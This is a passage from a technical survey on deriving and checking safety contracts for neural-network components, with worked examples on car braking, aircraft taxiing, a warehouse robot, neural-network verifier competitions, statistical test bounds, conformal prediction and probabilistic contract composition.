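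The braking car shows how this works. Let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The car can still stop as long as

d ≥ v²/16

This is the condition that the proof has to preserve. Suppose the car keeps a constant speed whenever it isn't braking fully, and the controller makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. The car may then go without braking until the next decision only if

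d ≥ v²/16 + 0.1v

The extra term is the distance the car covers in the meantime. At 20 m/s the second limit is 27 m, the same as in the controller's contract earlier. The network's contract therefore requires full braking in any state where the car can still stop but d is below the second limit. In all other states where the car can still stop, the contract allows any output.

If the network satisfies this contract, each decision preserves the first condition, so the condition holds forever. Teuber and colleagues prove more generally that once the network meets the derived formula, the original safety proof extends to the system containing the network, for an unlimited time. They applied the method to a standard benchmark in which networks advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved the networks safe in some scenarios and mapped the regions where they fail in others.

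The derived contract covers all speeds, whereas TaxiNet's contract depends on a coarse division into intervals. But writing the original proof takes expertise, and many tools for checking networks cannot directly handle the square of the speed in the formula. The contract also assumes that d is the real distance, so if the distance comes from a camera, the car needs a second contract for the estimate.

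### The quotient as a work order for a language model

The quotient, the formula for the contract of a missing part, depends on what engineers have written about the other parts. The braking controller's contract assumes estimates within 3 m, so the quotient is the 3 m limit. If the engineers instead write down the controller's actual rule, which is to brake fully from the first estimate of 30 m or less, the quotient is the looser condition worked out above.

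*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* proposes computing the quotient and giving it to a language model as the specification for a component to build. The test case is a simulated warehouse robot that drives 12 m to a dock while a worker crosses its path. The robot must stay at least 0.40 m from the worker, never exceed 0.5 m/s, and stop within 10 cm of the dock in 90 seconds. Its perception, localisation and drive already exist, and the missing component is the controller that sets its speed and rate of turn.

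Each existing part assumes a limit on how fast the robot turns. Perception tolerates at most 0.8 radians per second (46 degrees per second) while a person is in view, because the camera image and the laser scan stop lining up at higher speeds. The quotient includes all these limits, which a description of the mission alone would omit. A controller that spun at 1.2 radians per second passed every test in which idealised stand-ins replaced the other parts. In the full simulation, the spin disrupted localisation, and in all nine runs the robot stopped about 26 cm from the dock while its position estimate placed it inside the dock.

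The model receives the requirement, a description of the interface and a starting file. The code it writes has to pass 482 test scenarios in which the other parts perform as badly as their contracts allow. If the code fails, the model receives the worst cases and tries again, up to six times.

The 27-billion-parameter language model never wrote a controller that passed, and it also failed to write a filter that corrects the commands of an existing route follower. The researchers then let it choose from a menu of 384 ready-made filters, so the results are better evidence of how well the contract works as a test than of how well the model can design. Twelve filters met the derived requirement, and all of them were safe when the other parts were at the limits of their contracts. When the requirement stated only the mission, 112 filters met it, and 88 of those were unsafe.

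The model's own choices are weaker evidence. It chose a safe filter under the derived requirement, but its first choice under the mission-only requirement was also safe, and only 3 of 20 further choices under that requirement were unsafe. It also chose a safe filter when the task listed the other parts' limits in ordinary English. The experiment supports telling a designer what the neighbouring parts assume, but it does not show that a formula works better than a clear description.

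Ordinary trials would not have distinguished safe filters from unsafe ones either. In 30 standard runs of the full simulation, every model-chosen filter the researchers tested, including an unsafe one, kept the robot far enough from the worker. The researchers then searched for difficult conditions that the contracts allow. Under those conditions, the robot came too close in 6 of 22 runs with the unsafe filter, once within 14 cm. With the filter chosen under the derived requirement, it stayed more than 1.4 m away in all 4 runs.

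The language model did better at perception. With the controller fixed, the quotient required distance reports that were at most 0.40 seconds old and overstated the distance to the worker by at most 0.30 m. The model wrote code that combines camera detections with laser scans to locate the worker. Its first version failed when a scan was missing. The researchers added that case to the tests, the model rewrote the code, and the robot then met its requirement in all 30 runs.

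### When no component can meet the contract

These calculations do not ensure that a suitable component exists. TaxiNet's contract allows many wrong estimates but no dangerous ones, and the real network sometimes produces dangerous estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of TaxiNet breaking its contract at some point during a run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. If errors are independent, a network that breaks its contract on one image in a thousand has only a 37 per cent chance of processing a thousand images without a violation.

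A contract can also require knowledge of future events. The robot's localisation assumes slow turning during the two seconds before every stop, but the controller can't know two seconds ahead that a worker will step out. Some behaviours satisfy the quotient, but a controller that reacts only to past events might be unable to produce them. Here the controller can avoid the problem by always turning slowly. For other contracts there may be no such rule, and the formula doesn't indicate when this is the case.

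One answer is to change something other than the network. If the braking controller's threshold rises from 30 m to 35 m, the network may overestimate the distance by 8 m instead of 3 m at 27 m, the top of the critical range, but braking starts earlier. Engineers can also add a sensor, or restrict the system to conditions in which the network does well, as the refinement of perception contracts does. It is useful to learn that nothing can satisfy a contract before anyone spends money on training, provided that the model used to derive it isn't too coarse.

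### Contracts about states that the system cannot observe

All four methods can produce conditions on the true state of the world. During development, a simulator supplies that state. In operation, the car uses a network to estimate distance because the true distance is unavailable, so the car can't directly check whether an estimate is acceptable.

Păsăreanu and colleagues respond by generating a second contract that mentions only the estimates. It can be stricter than the full contract, because one sequence of estimates may fit several true positions and has to be safe in all of them. In the worst case, no sequence is safe in all of them. The estimates-only contract works well for TaxiNet, but only because the aircraft model is so simple. The aircraft starts in a known position and each command has one definite effect, so the commands alone determine where it is. The contract has exactly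 one state for every position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, wind and worn tyres would make the position less certain with every step.

Another reply is to run a perception contract in reverse. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from an estimate y and collect all the true states that could have produced it:

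M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The controller then treats the most dangerous of these states as the true one. If the braking network's estimate is 32 m and its error is at most 3 m, the obstacle may be only 29 m away, so the controller uses 29 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe as long as the true state is always in the set.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, 54 combinations in all. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With perfect perception it was safe in every combination, but with two ordinary vision networks it failed in 45, all of them in five deliberately severe kinds of fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 per cent on average. In the other 12, the true state was at some point missing from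 the set. They had trained another network to predict the sets instead of computing them from a proven contract, and on test data the predicted set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. The theorem requires 100 per cent, so the safety of the 33 corrected combinations was shown only by experiment.

The method also needs one state that is clearly the most dangerous. For distance this is easy, because braking that is sufficient at 29 m is also sufficient at 32 m. Lane position is harder, because if the car might be at either edge, steering away from one takes it towards the other. Miao and colleagues measure risk by distance from the lane's centre, which does not distinguish between the two sides.

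*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* handles hidden states with safety margins. The robot has to stay at least 0.40 m from the worker, but the controller receives only a reported distance that may be 0.30 m too long and 0.40 seconds old, while both keep moving. With margins for the error, the delay and the movement, the controller may drive the robot at full speed only while the reported distance is at least about 1.6 m.

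Margins of this size rule out designs that would have been safe. In a smaller test with 288 of the filters, 24 were safe. The exact quotient accepted all 24, but the version with margins accepted only 12. When perception reports were allowed to be 0.80 seconds old, 12 filters were still safe. The exact quotient accepted all 12, and the version with margins accepted none. Much of the strictness in a derived contract can therefore come from the link to sensor data rather than the system requirement.

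### When a symbol does not mean what the contract assumes

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues raised a different objection, arguing that contracts are insufficient if the interface between two components does not preserve the meaning of what passes through it. A format check can confirm that the network outputs a number and the controller takes one as input, but not that the number means the same thing in both components.

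Suppose the braking network estimates the distance from the camera, which sits 1.5 m behind the front bumper, while the controller treats the estimate as the distance from the bumper. The network's estimate stays within 3 m of the true distance from the camera, and the controller brakes once the estimate is 30 m or less, so each team can show that its part satisfies the contract as the team understands it. But the estimate can be just above 30 m when the bumper is only 25.5 m from the obstacle. The car then travels another 2 m before the next image, starts braking at 23.5 m, and hits the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s.

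Modern systems often pass on more than single numbers. Software may convert a network's output into logical statements, such as "the landing area is clear", for a planner to reason with. Zheng and colleagues point out that a conversion error can produce a well-formed statement and still invalidate every conclusion drawn from it. For example, if the conversion drops the probability, a 60 per cent chance that the area is clear becomes "clear", and the aircraft may land on someone even if the planner reasons correctly.

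Zheng and colleagues propose that each interface define its units, coordinate system, object categories and period of validity, and that it carry the uncertainty and origin of each item. A component should also be able to output "unknown" instead of a guess. Engineers would have to show that every conversion preserves the information that later reasoning depends on. Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda and do not test it experimentally themselves.

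For distances and times, the proposal is ordinary engineering, and careful definitions would have prevented the 1.5 m mistake. Categories such as "pedestrian" are harder to define, because no formula determines whether they include a child on a scooter or a person in a wheelchair. A contract that uses the word "pedestrian" therefore has the same problem that prompted the search for derived contracts. Working down from the system requirement reduces this problem, because braking requires the distance to any solid object, regardless of its category.

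## Showing that a network keeps its contract

After a team derives a contract for the braking network, it has to show that the trained network satisfies the contract. The contract might require every distance estimate made in daylight with a clean lens to be within 3 m of the true distance. The team can try to prove this mathematically, or it can run tests and calculate how often the network is likely to fail.

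### How a solver bounds a network's outputs

A verification tool for neural networks takes a network, a region of inputs (the contract's assumption) and a condition on the outputs (its guarantee). The region might contain every image whose pixel values are all within 1 per cent of those in a given photograph. The condition might be that the estimated distance stays between 23 m and 29 m. The tool proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

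Suppose, for example, that a very small network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. The contract requires y ≤ 1.5. Only one neuron can be above zero at a time, so y never exceeds 1 and the network keeps its contract.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the condition, because the method bounds each neuron separately, even though the two can't both reach 1 for the same x.

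Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, straight lines bound both neurons from above:

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the condition.

In larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose as well. The tool then splits the problem into cases, which is called branch and bound. In the example, it could treat positive and negative x separately. In each case one neuron is always zero, so even plain intervals give y ≤ 1. Splitting can eventually settle any question about a ReLU network, but every neuron that may be either zero or positive within the region can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be more than 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore split where splitting tightens the bounds most, and drop a case as soon as its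 bounds prove the condition.

### Regions around known inputs

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed building a network's contract from many small proofs of this kind. Their example was ACAS Xu, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to help drones avoid collisions. It used 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and it chooses either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns.

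The researchers combined values that experts had identified as important into 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advice. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby inputs with the same correct advice, and each group defined a region with a centre and a radius. Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, then checked whether the network gave that advice throughout each region.

This produced proofs for 177 regions. In 125 of them, the network never gives any other advice. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular wrong answers. Such a partial result can still be useful. For example, a car can tolerate a network that sometimes mistakes a green light for a yellow one, as long as it never mistakes red for green.

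One of the regions gives this contract, where x₁ to x₅ are the five inputs after rescaling:

- assumption: |x₁ − 0.19| + |x₂ − 0.31| + |x₃ − 0.28| + |x₄ − 0.33| + |x₅ − 0.33| ≤ 0.28
- guarantee: the advice is "clear of conflict"

The contract covers only this region, which fills less than 0.05 per cent of the input space if each rescaled input spans a range of 1. The proof also doesn't show that "clear of conflict" is the right advice throughout the region. The correct advice is known only at the sampled points, and the method assumes it is the same in between. That assumption is plausible in the middle of a dense cluster but less so near its edge, where the right advice may change.

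Păsăreanu and colleagues also describe how such regions could help prove that a car stops within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The braking system's contract ensures that the car stops if the network reports red. The network's contract combines all the proved regions. But the conclusion follows only if every image of a red light the camera might take falls in a proved region labeled "red", and nobody knows how to establish that for images.

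### What verifiers can handle now

Solvers have improved greatly since Reluplex. The best measure of this is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

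The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
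| Small YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu questions once took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a 116-second limit for each. The questions about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The size limits that Bensalem and colleagues described in 2023 have therefore risen considerably.

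Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet 77 of their 200 questions stayed open, partly because the benchmark excludes questions that a simple method could answer and most of those with easily found counterexamples. The set of classifiers trained to be verifiable is also deliberately hard. Its 60 questions come from a pool of 60,000, of which α,β-CROWN had failed to settle only 5 per cent within 1,000 seconds each.

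Those classifiers also show that a network can be far from a useful contract even when the solver succeeds. One of them labels 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the solver could prove that the label stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the three traffic sign classifiers, although two of them recognise more than 95 per cent of German signs in ordinary tests.

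Contracts derived from physics can be nonlinear, like the stopping rule, which includes the square of the speed. A new standard format lets engineers write such conditions directly. In the competition, the three best tools each settled at least 49 of 50 questions on a nonlinear benchmark for adaptive cruise control.

**Verifiers can give wrong answers.** Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect. One tool gave 955, many due to a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That result is hard to evaluate because the benchmark contains hardly any false properties that would expose a mistake. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

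Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions, and none of its answers were scored as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal that every verifier output a proof others can check. A team would then not have to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Rounding leaves a smaller gap, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. An answer very close to the limit may therefore change from one machine to another. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter bound than the contract requires, such as an error of at most 2.9 m when the limit is 3 m.

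### From pixel changes to real scenes

The main objection to these proofs is that each covers only a mathematical neighbourhood of one input. The region around a photograph of a pedestrian contains countless versions of it with faint noise added, but not the same pedestrian half a metre further left or in a different coat. A contract about the real world needs to cover all images of a pedestrian, and proofs around thousands of photographs would still not do that.

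Some researchers respond by describing the region in terms of the scene. One VNN-COMP benchmark closely resembles the braking example. As in *Closing the Loop*, a generative network turns a distance and four other numbers into an image. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate matches the original distance within a small margin. Of 21 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that this property held in 8, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unresolved.

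Such a proof covers a range of distances and surroundings, which is much closer to what the contract describes. The ranges are small, though, and the proof again covers only images that the generator can produce. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) calls it an open question whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment.

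Another approach calculates how an image changes when the camera moves. In an indoor benchmark based on detailed 3D scans, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found 6 counterexamples. But the camera movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, while the braking car travels 2 m between two images, which is 200,000 times as far.

The objection is much weaker for networks that receive physical quantities instead of images. A range of speeds and distances describes real physical conditions, and one proof may cover the contract's whole assumption. In a benchmark on control systems, tools had to check 12 safety conditions for every state within given limits, not only near sampled points. Three tools settled all 12, proving half and refuting the other half. So a proof can be nearly complete evidence that a neural controller keeps its contract, but for a camera network it mostly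 shows that the output is stable near known images.

A counterexample is often more useful than a proof to developers of camera networks. The workflow that Bensalem and colleagues describe from the FOCETA project therefore searches for failures first and starts formal verification only when the search finds none.

### How many tests are enough?

Testing doesn't require a mathematical description of the images, because the camera supplies them. The team drives towards obstacles under the conditions in the contract, measures the true distance with a more accurate instrument, and counts how often the network's estimate is more than 3 m off. It then has to infer from that count how often such errors will occur in future drives.

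The standard answer is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. Suppose that the network succeeds with an unknown probability p in each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. If this chance is below 5 per cent for some value of p, a perfect record would be surprising at that success rate, and the team can reject it. The lowest value that it can't reject is its lower bound on the success rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

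p = 0.05^(1/n)

To claim a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs 2,995 tests without a failure. This is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ, the chance that a network with a success rate of exactly 99.9 per cent passes all n tests, is at most 5 per cent.

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to 4,742, because the team must then calculate how likely it would be to see at most one failure. The team has to choose the number of tests in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. Raising the target success rate to 99.9999 per cent requires about three million tests without a failure.

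A network that processes ten images a second and estimates correctly on 99.9 per cent of them still makes one bad estimate every 100 seconds on average.

The confidence level describes the test procedure, not this particular network. A network with a success rate just under 99.9 per cent will pass all 2,995 tests about one time in twenty. If a supplier tests twenty such networks and submits only those that pass, there is a 64 per cent chance that it submits at least one unsatisfactory network. The same problem arises if developers retrain a network after each failure and repeat the same tests until it passes, so they need fresh tests for the final version.

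Independence is also easy to violate. The camera takes 2,995 images in five minutes, but if the network misjudges a lorry in one image, it will probably misjudge it in the next. Five minutes on one road in one kind of light is therefore closer to a single test than to 2,995. Separate approaches to different obstacles, on different days and roads, come much closer to the independent tests that the formula requires.

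The tests must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the car. Bensalem and colleagues build this into the definition of a failure rate, in which each input counts according to how likely it is to occur:

failure rate = Σ (probability of input x), summed over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

These probabilities form the operational profile, and a network's failure rate depends on that profile. Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 approaches by day and once in 50 at night. It succeeds in 99.97 per cent of all approaches if 1 per cent of them happen at night, but in only 99.4 per cent if 30 per cent do.

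### Conformal prediction

Counting test failures requires a fixed limit, such as 3 m, that defines a failure. Conformal prediction instead calculates the limit that the data support.

Suppose the team records 99 approaches that it didn't use for training, and notes the largest error in each. It sorts these 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as its bound. If the next approach is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the lowest 95 places, and so of not exceeding the bound. The team doesn't need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

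In general, with N recorded runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than N, there are too few runs to give any bound. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 runs, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee at least 999.

If the bound in the example is 2.8 m, the data support the 3 m contract for at least 95 per cent of approaches. If it is 3.4 m, the data don't support that contract, but the team could change the contract to 3.4 m and raise the controller's braking threshold from 30 m to 30.4 m.

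For the next run to be "like the others", it must be exchangeable with the recorded runs, meaning that every order in which all these runs might have occurred is equally likely. Successive images from one drive are not exchangeable, because the errors depend on what happened earlier in the drive. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore treats each complete run as one sample with one score. The errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way, and with the chosen probability the bound holds at every sampling time of a new run.

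The alternative is to calculate a separate bound for each point in time and add up the failure probabilities. For 100 images and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.05 per cent, so the team needs at least 1,999 runs instead of 19. Geng and colleagues point out that the bounds also become too wide to be practical as the runs get longer.

A single bound for the whole run also has a drawback, because it must cover the largest errors in any state. The braking network might be off by 9 m for obstacles 80 m away, where errors hardly matter, and by only 2.5 m for those closer than 40 m. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions, calculate a bound for each, and split the permitted failure probability between them. If near and far distances each receive 2.5 per cent, both bounds hold throughout a run with a probability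 of at least 95 per cent. An optimisation algorithm chooses the regions and their shares. It gives more weight to the start of a run, because early errors accumulate, and to states that the system visits often.

Geng and colleagues then treat the bounds as certain and calculate every state the vehicle could reach. If the bounds hold with 95 per cent probability, the whole run stays within the calculated states with at least that probability. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, with a network that estimates the car's state from images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the calculated sets of states were significantly smaller than those from an earlier method whose bounds depended on time instead of state. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that a vehicle never reaches an unsafe state.

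**A conformal guarantee is an average.** The 95 per cent is averaged over both the random choice of recorded runs and the random new run. A team that happens to record 99 easy approaches will get a bound that fails more than 5 per cent of the time. If a team uses the largest error from 999 runs as its bound, the conformal guarantee is 99.9 per cent, but there is a 37 per cent chance that this particular bound covers less than 99.9 per cent of future runs. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the team needs 2,995 runs, the same number as for failure-free tests, because the calculation is the same.

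The recorded runs come from the complete system, so a conformal bound on its own is evidence about the network only in the car and with the controller used in those runs, whereas a contract is supposed to hold in any environment that satisfies its assumption. If engineers replace the controller with one that brakes later, the network will process more images of nearby obstacles, and the old bound may no longer apply even though the network is unchanged.

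### When the road differs from the test data

Test counts and conformal bounds apply only to conditions like those in which the data was recorded. If the team recorded its data in summer and the car drives in snow, neither can be used to predict how the network will perform. Recording more summer drives doesn't help, because it adds no data on snow.

The team can exclude snow in the contract's assumption, so that the data need only represent the remaining conditions. It can also test each condition separately. In the earlier example, 2,995 approaches at night would almost certainly have revealed the high failure rate that did not show in the overall average. Separate testing removes the dependence on how often each condition occurs, but ten conditions require almost 30,000 tests, and more if all ten claims are to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. The result also still depends on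 the mix of situations within each condition, since a label such as "night" covers both a lit high street and an unlit country lane.

The calculation can also allow for a limited share of future runs that differ from the recorded ones. If that share is 2 per cent and nothing is known about those runs, a 95 per cent guarantee becomes 0.98 × 95, or about 93 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is hard to justify because it concerns situations that the team hasn't recorded.

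Data from cars in use can help check such a figure. Bensalem and colleagues argue that checks before deployment may be insufficient, because some uncertainties in the environment are unknown during development. They propose analysing recorded operating data to estimate whether the system is likely to run without failure for, say, the next hour. For the braking network, at least some cars need an independent way of measuring distance to check the camera's estimates against.

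## Contracts that hold only with some probability

Most of the evidence about a camera network comes from tests, which support claims such as "the error stays within 3 m in at least 99 per cent of approaches". The network's contract is then probabilistic, meaning engineers claim only that it holds with at least a stated probability.

The ordinary rules for composition no longer apply directly. The braking controller's contract assumes estimates accurate to within 3 m. That assumption fails in up to 1 per cent of approaches, and the controller can then do anything without breaking its contract. Proving that the controller meets its contract therefore doesn't prove that the car always stops in time. Engineers can claim at most that it stops in time in some large share of approaches, and they need a rule for calculating that share.

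### Writing the probability into the contract

One option is to make the probability part of the assumption or the guarantee. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, build contracts from statements of the form

P(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p

where μ is a quantity calculated from the system's variables. Let B be the charge of a battery as a fraction of its capacity. With μ = 0.3 − B and p = 0.95, the statement requires a charge of at least 30 per cent with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For a given model of the system, such a statement is simply true or false, so the usual definitions of refinement and consistency still work.

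Their main example is the electrical system of an aircraft, in which three generators and two batteries supply loads that draw random amounts of power. The contract assumes that the batteries start between 20 and 100 per cent full and that at least two generators work. It guarantees, among other things, that the 30 per cent rule holds at each of the next 20 time steps. A tool confirmed that the contract is consistent and generated a controller from it. In each of 500 simulated runs, a generator failed partway through. At every step, the charge met the 30 per cent rule in more than 95 per cent of the runs.

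The method covers only systems with linear equations and randomness of a known form, such as normally distributed noise or random switching between a few fixed modes. Where an exact calculation is impractical, the tool checks a stricter condition and a looser one, and the result is inconclusive if only the looser one holds. The aircraft example contains no learned component. The errors of a neural network that processes camera images seldom follow a distribution known in advance, so engineers have to estimate from tests how often they occur.

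### Attaching a probability to an ordinary contract

The alternative is to keep the contract unchanged and state how likely it is to hold. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for whole systems. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes and simulating what happens in them.

Engineers first divide the system into components. For each one, they list the inputs from other components, the outputs, the sensor values it reads and the actions it takes in the world. The code inside may be a few lines of arithmetic or a black box such as a neural network. A simulated run then proceeds as follows:

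1. The Scenic program draws a starting scene at random, including details such as the weather and the width of the car ahead.
2. Each component computes its outputs from the scene, its inputs and whatever it has stored.
3. The simulator moves the world forward by one time step, taking the components' actions into account.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the scenario ends.

The resulting trace records the scene and all component values at every step. A trace satisfies a contract if it violates the assumption or meets the guarantee, as in the ordinary definition. The probability of the contract is the probability that a random trace satisfies it.

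The probability thus applies to whole runs. If the contract requires every estimate to be accurate, a run fails whether it contains one bad estimate or a hundred.

Runs in which the assumption fails count as successes, so the success rate can overstate how well a component performs when the assumption holds. Suppose a network's contract assumes daylight, but only a tenth of the simulated runs take place by day. The network could break its contract in 10 per cent of the daytime runs and still satisfy it in 99 per cent of all runs. To learn how well it performs by day, engineers have to sample only daytime scenes.

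### Evidence from tests, proofs and declared assumptions

For each contract, ScenicProver needs a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds and the confidence c that this bound is correct. Tests can supply both. The tool simulates a chosen number of runs, counts those that satisfy the contract and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound. This works for any component the simulator can run, but the result applies only to the simulated system. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

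A user can prove a contract in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. ScenicProver assigns the contract a probability of 1 if the proof passes the check and 0 if it fails. The tool can translate into Lean only components built from arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum, maximum and rounding, which is enough for a simple safety rule in a controller.

Engineers can also declare that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence, for example because a sensor's manufacturer guarantees it. ScenicProver accepts the declaration without checking it. A team can draft the whole argument using such declarations and replace some of them with tests or proofs later.

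### The combination rule

When ScenicProver composes two contracts, it calculates the new bound and confidence as

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ · c₂

Suppose the braking network and the brakes each satisfy their contracts with a probability of at least 0.99, and the engineers have proved that the controller always satisfies its contract. In 1,000 typical runs, the network and the brakes each fail in at most 10. In the worst case these are 20 different runs, which leaves 980 in which both satisfy their contracts. The bound for the pair is therefore 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98. The controller's probability is 1, so the bound for the whole car is 0.98 + 1 − 1 = 0.98.

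This calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent. Rain may blur the images and also make the road slippery, so that the network and the brakes often fail in the same runs. The true probability that neither fails is then higher than 0.98, and the bound remains correct. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so for two good components the bound is only slightly lower than the result under independence.

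The guarantee for the whole system weakens as the number of components grows, because their failure probabilities add up. If each component meets its contract with probability 0.99, the bound for twenty components is only 0.80, and for a hundred it is 0. To reach 0.99 with twenty components, each needs 0.9995. Confidence also falls, since twenty bounds at 95 per cent confidence have a combined confidence of 36 per cent. A team that wants 95 per cent overall needs about 99.7 per cent for each bound. By the usual formula, every component must then pass almost 12,000 tests without a failure. Proving that even a few components meet their contracts removes a large part of this work.

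Multiplying the confidences does require independence between the pieces of evidence, which Vin and colleagues state as an assumption. It fails if engineers test two contracts on the same simulated runs, which the tool allows, because an unusually easy batch of runs can make both bounds too high. The formula c₁ + c₂ − 1 doesn't need the assumption. The two formulas give nearly the same result when there are few contracts and the confidence in each is high. For two bounds at 99.9 per cent confidence, both give 99.8 per cent.

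A greater danger is that the probabilities refer to different sets of conditions. If the brake supplier measured 99 per cent on a dry test track, that figure is not valid for a mixture of dry and icy roads. The combination rule requires both bounds to apply to the same distribution of runs, but the arithmetic does not show whether they do.

The same rule applies to conjunction and merging, where two contracts concern a single component. Refinement is simpler. If contract A refines contract B, then B is at least as likely to hold as A, so A's bound and confidence also apply to B.

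### Proving some conditions and testing the rest

Vin and colleagues add an operation of their own, the weak merge. It suits a component that engineers can prove correct in some conditions but have to test in others. Let q be the probability that a run meets the first contract's assumption. If that contract holds with probability p₁ in those runs and the second holds with probability p₂ in all other runs, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least

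p₁q + p₂(1 − q)

Suppose that 70 per cent of runs take place by day and the rest at night. Engineers have proved that the contract holds by day, and tests give a lower bound of 0.98 on the probability that it holds at night. The lower bound for all runs is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.994.

In practice, ScenicProver doesn't need the value of q. It draws random starting scenes, counts those in the proved conditions as successes, and simulates only the others. This works only if the starting scene determines which contract applies. The width of the car ahead doesn't change during a run, so it can be checked at the start. But if it can start to rain halfway through, a run that starts dry still has to be simulated.

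The merge is weak because the new contract guarantees only that one of the two original guarantees holds. If one contract limits the error to 0.1 m in clear weather and the other limits it to 0.5 m in rain, the rest of the system can rely only on the 0.5 m limit, even in clear weather. The merge loses nothing when both contracts have the same guarantee, as in the two case studies.

### The braking study

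In the braking study, a car follows another at no more than 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) and must always stay more than 5 m behind it. A radar, a laser and a camera measure the distance, and the perception system outputs the median of their three readings. The perception system's contract limits the error to 0.1 m throughout a run. The radar's assumed guarantee applies if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, the laser's applies if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

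When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. This proves the perception contract for 35 per cent of the scenes and leaves 65 per cent to test. The researchers also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that full braking slows the car as specified with 99 per cent probability.

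After eight hours of simulation, the bound for perception was 95.59 per cent. Subtracting the 1 per cent for the brakes gives a bound of 94.59 per cent for the car, at 99.8 per cent confidence. Eight hours of simulation without the proof for easy conditions gave a bound of 91.55 per cent, which the version with the proof passed within 15 minutes.

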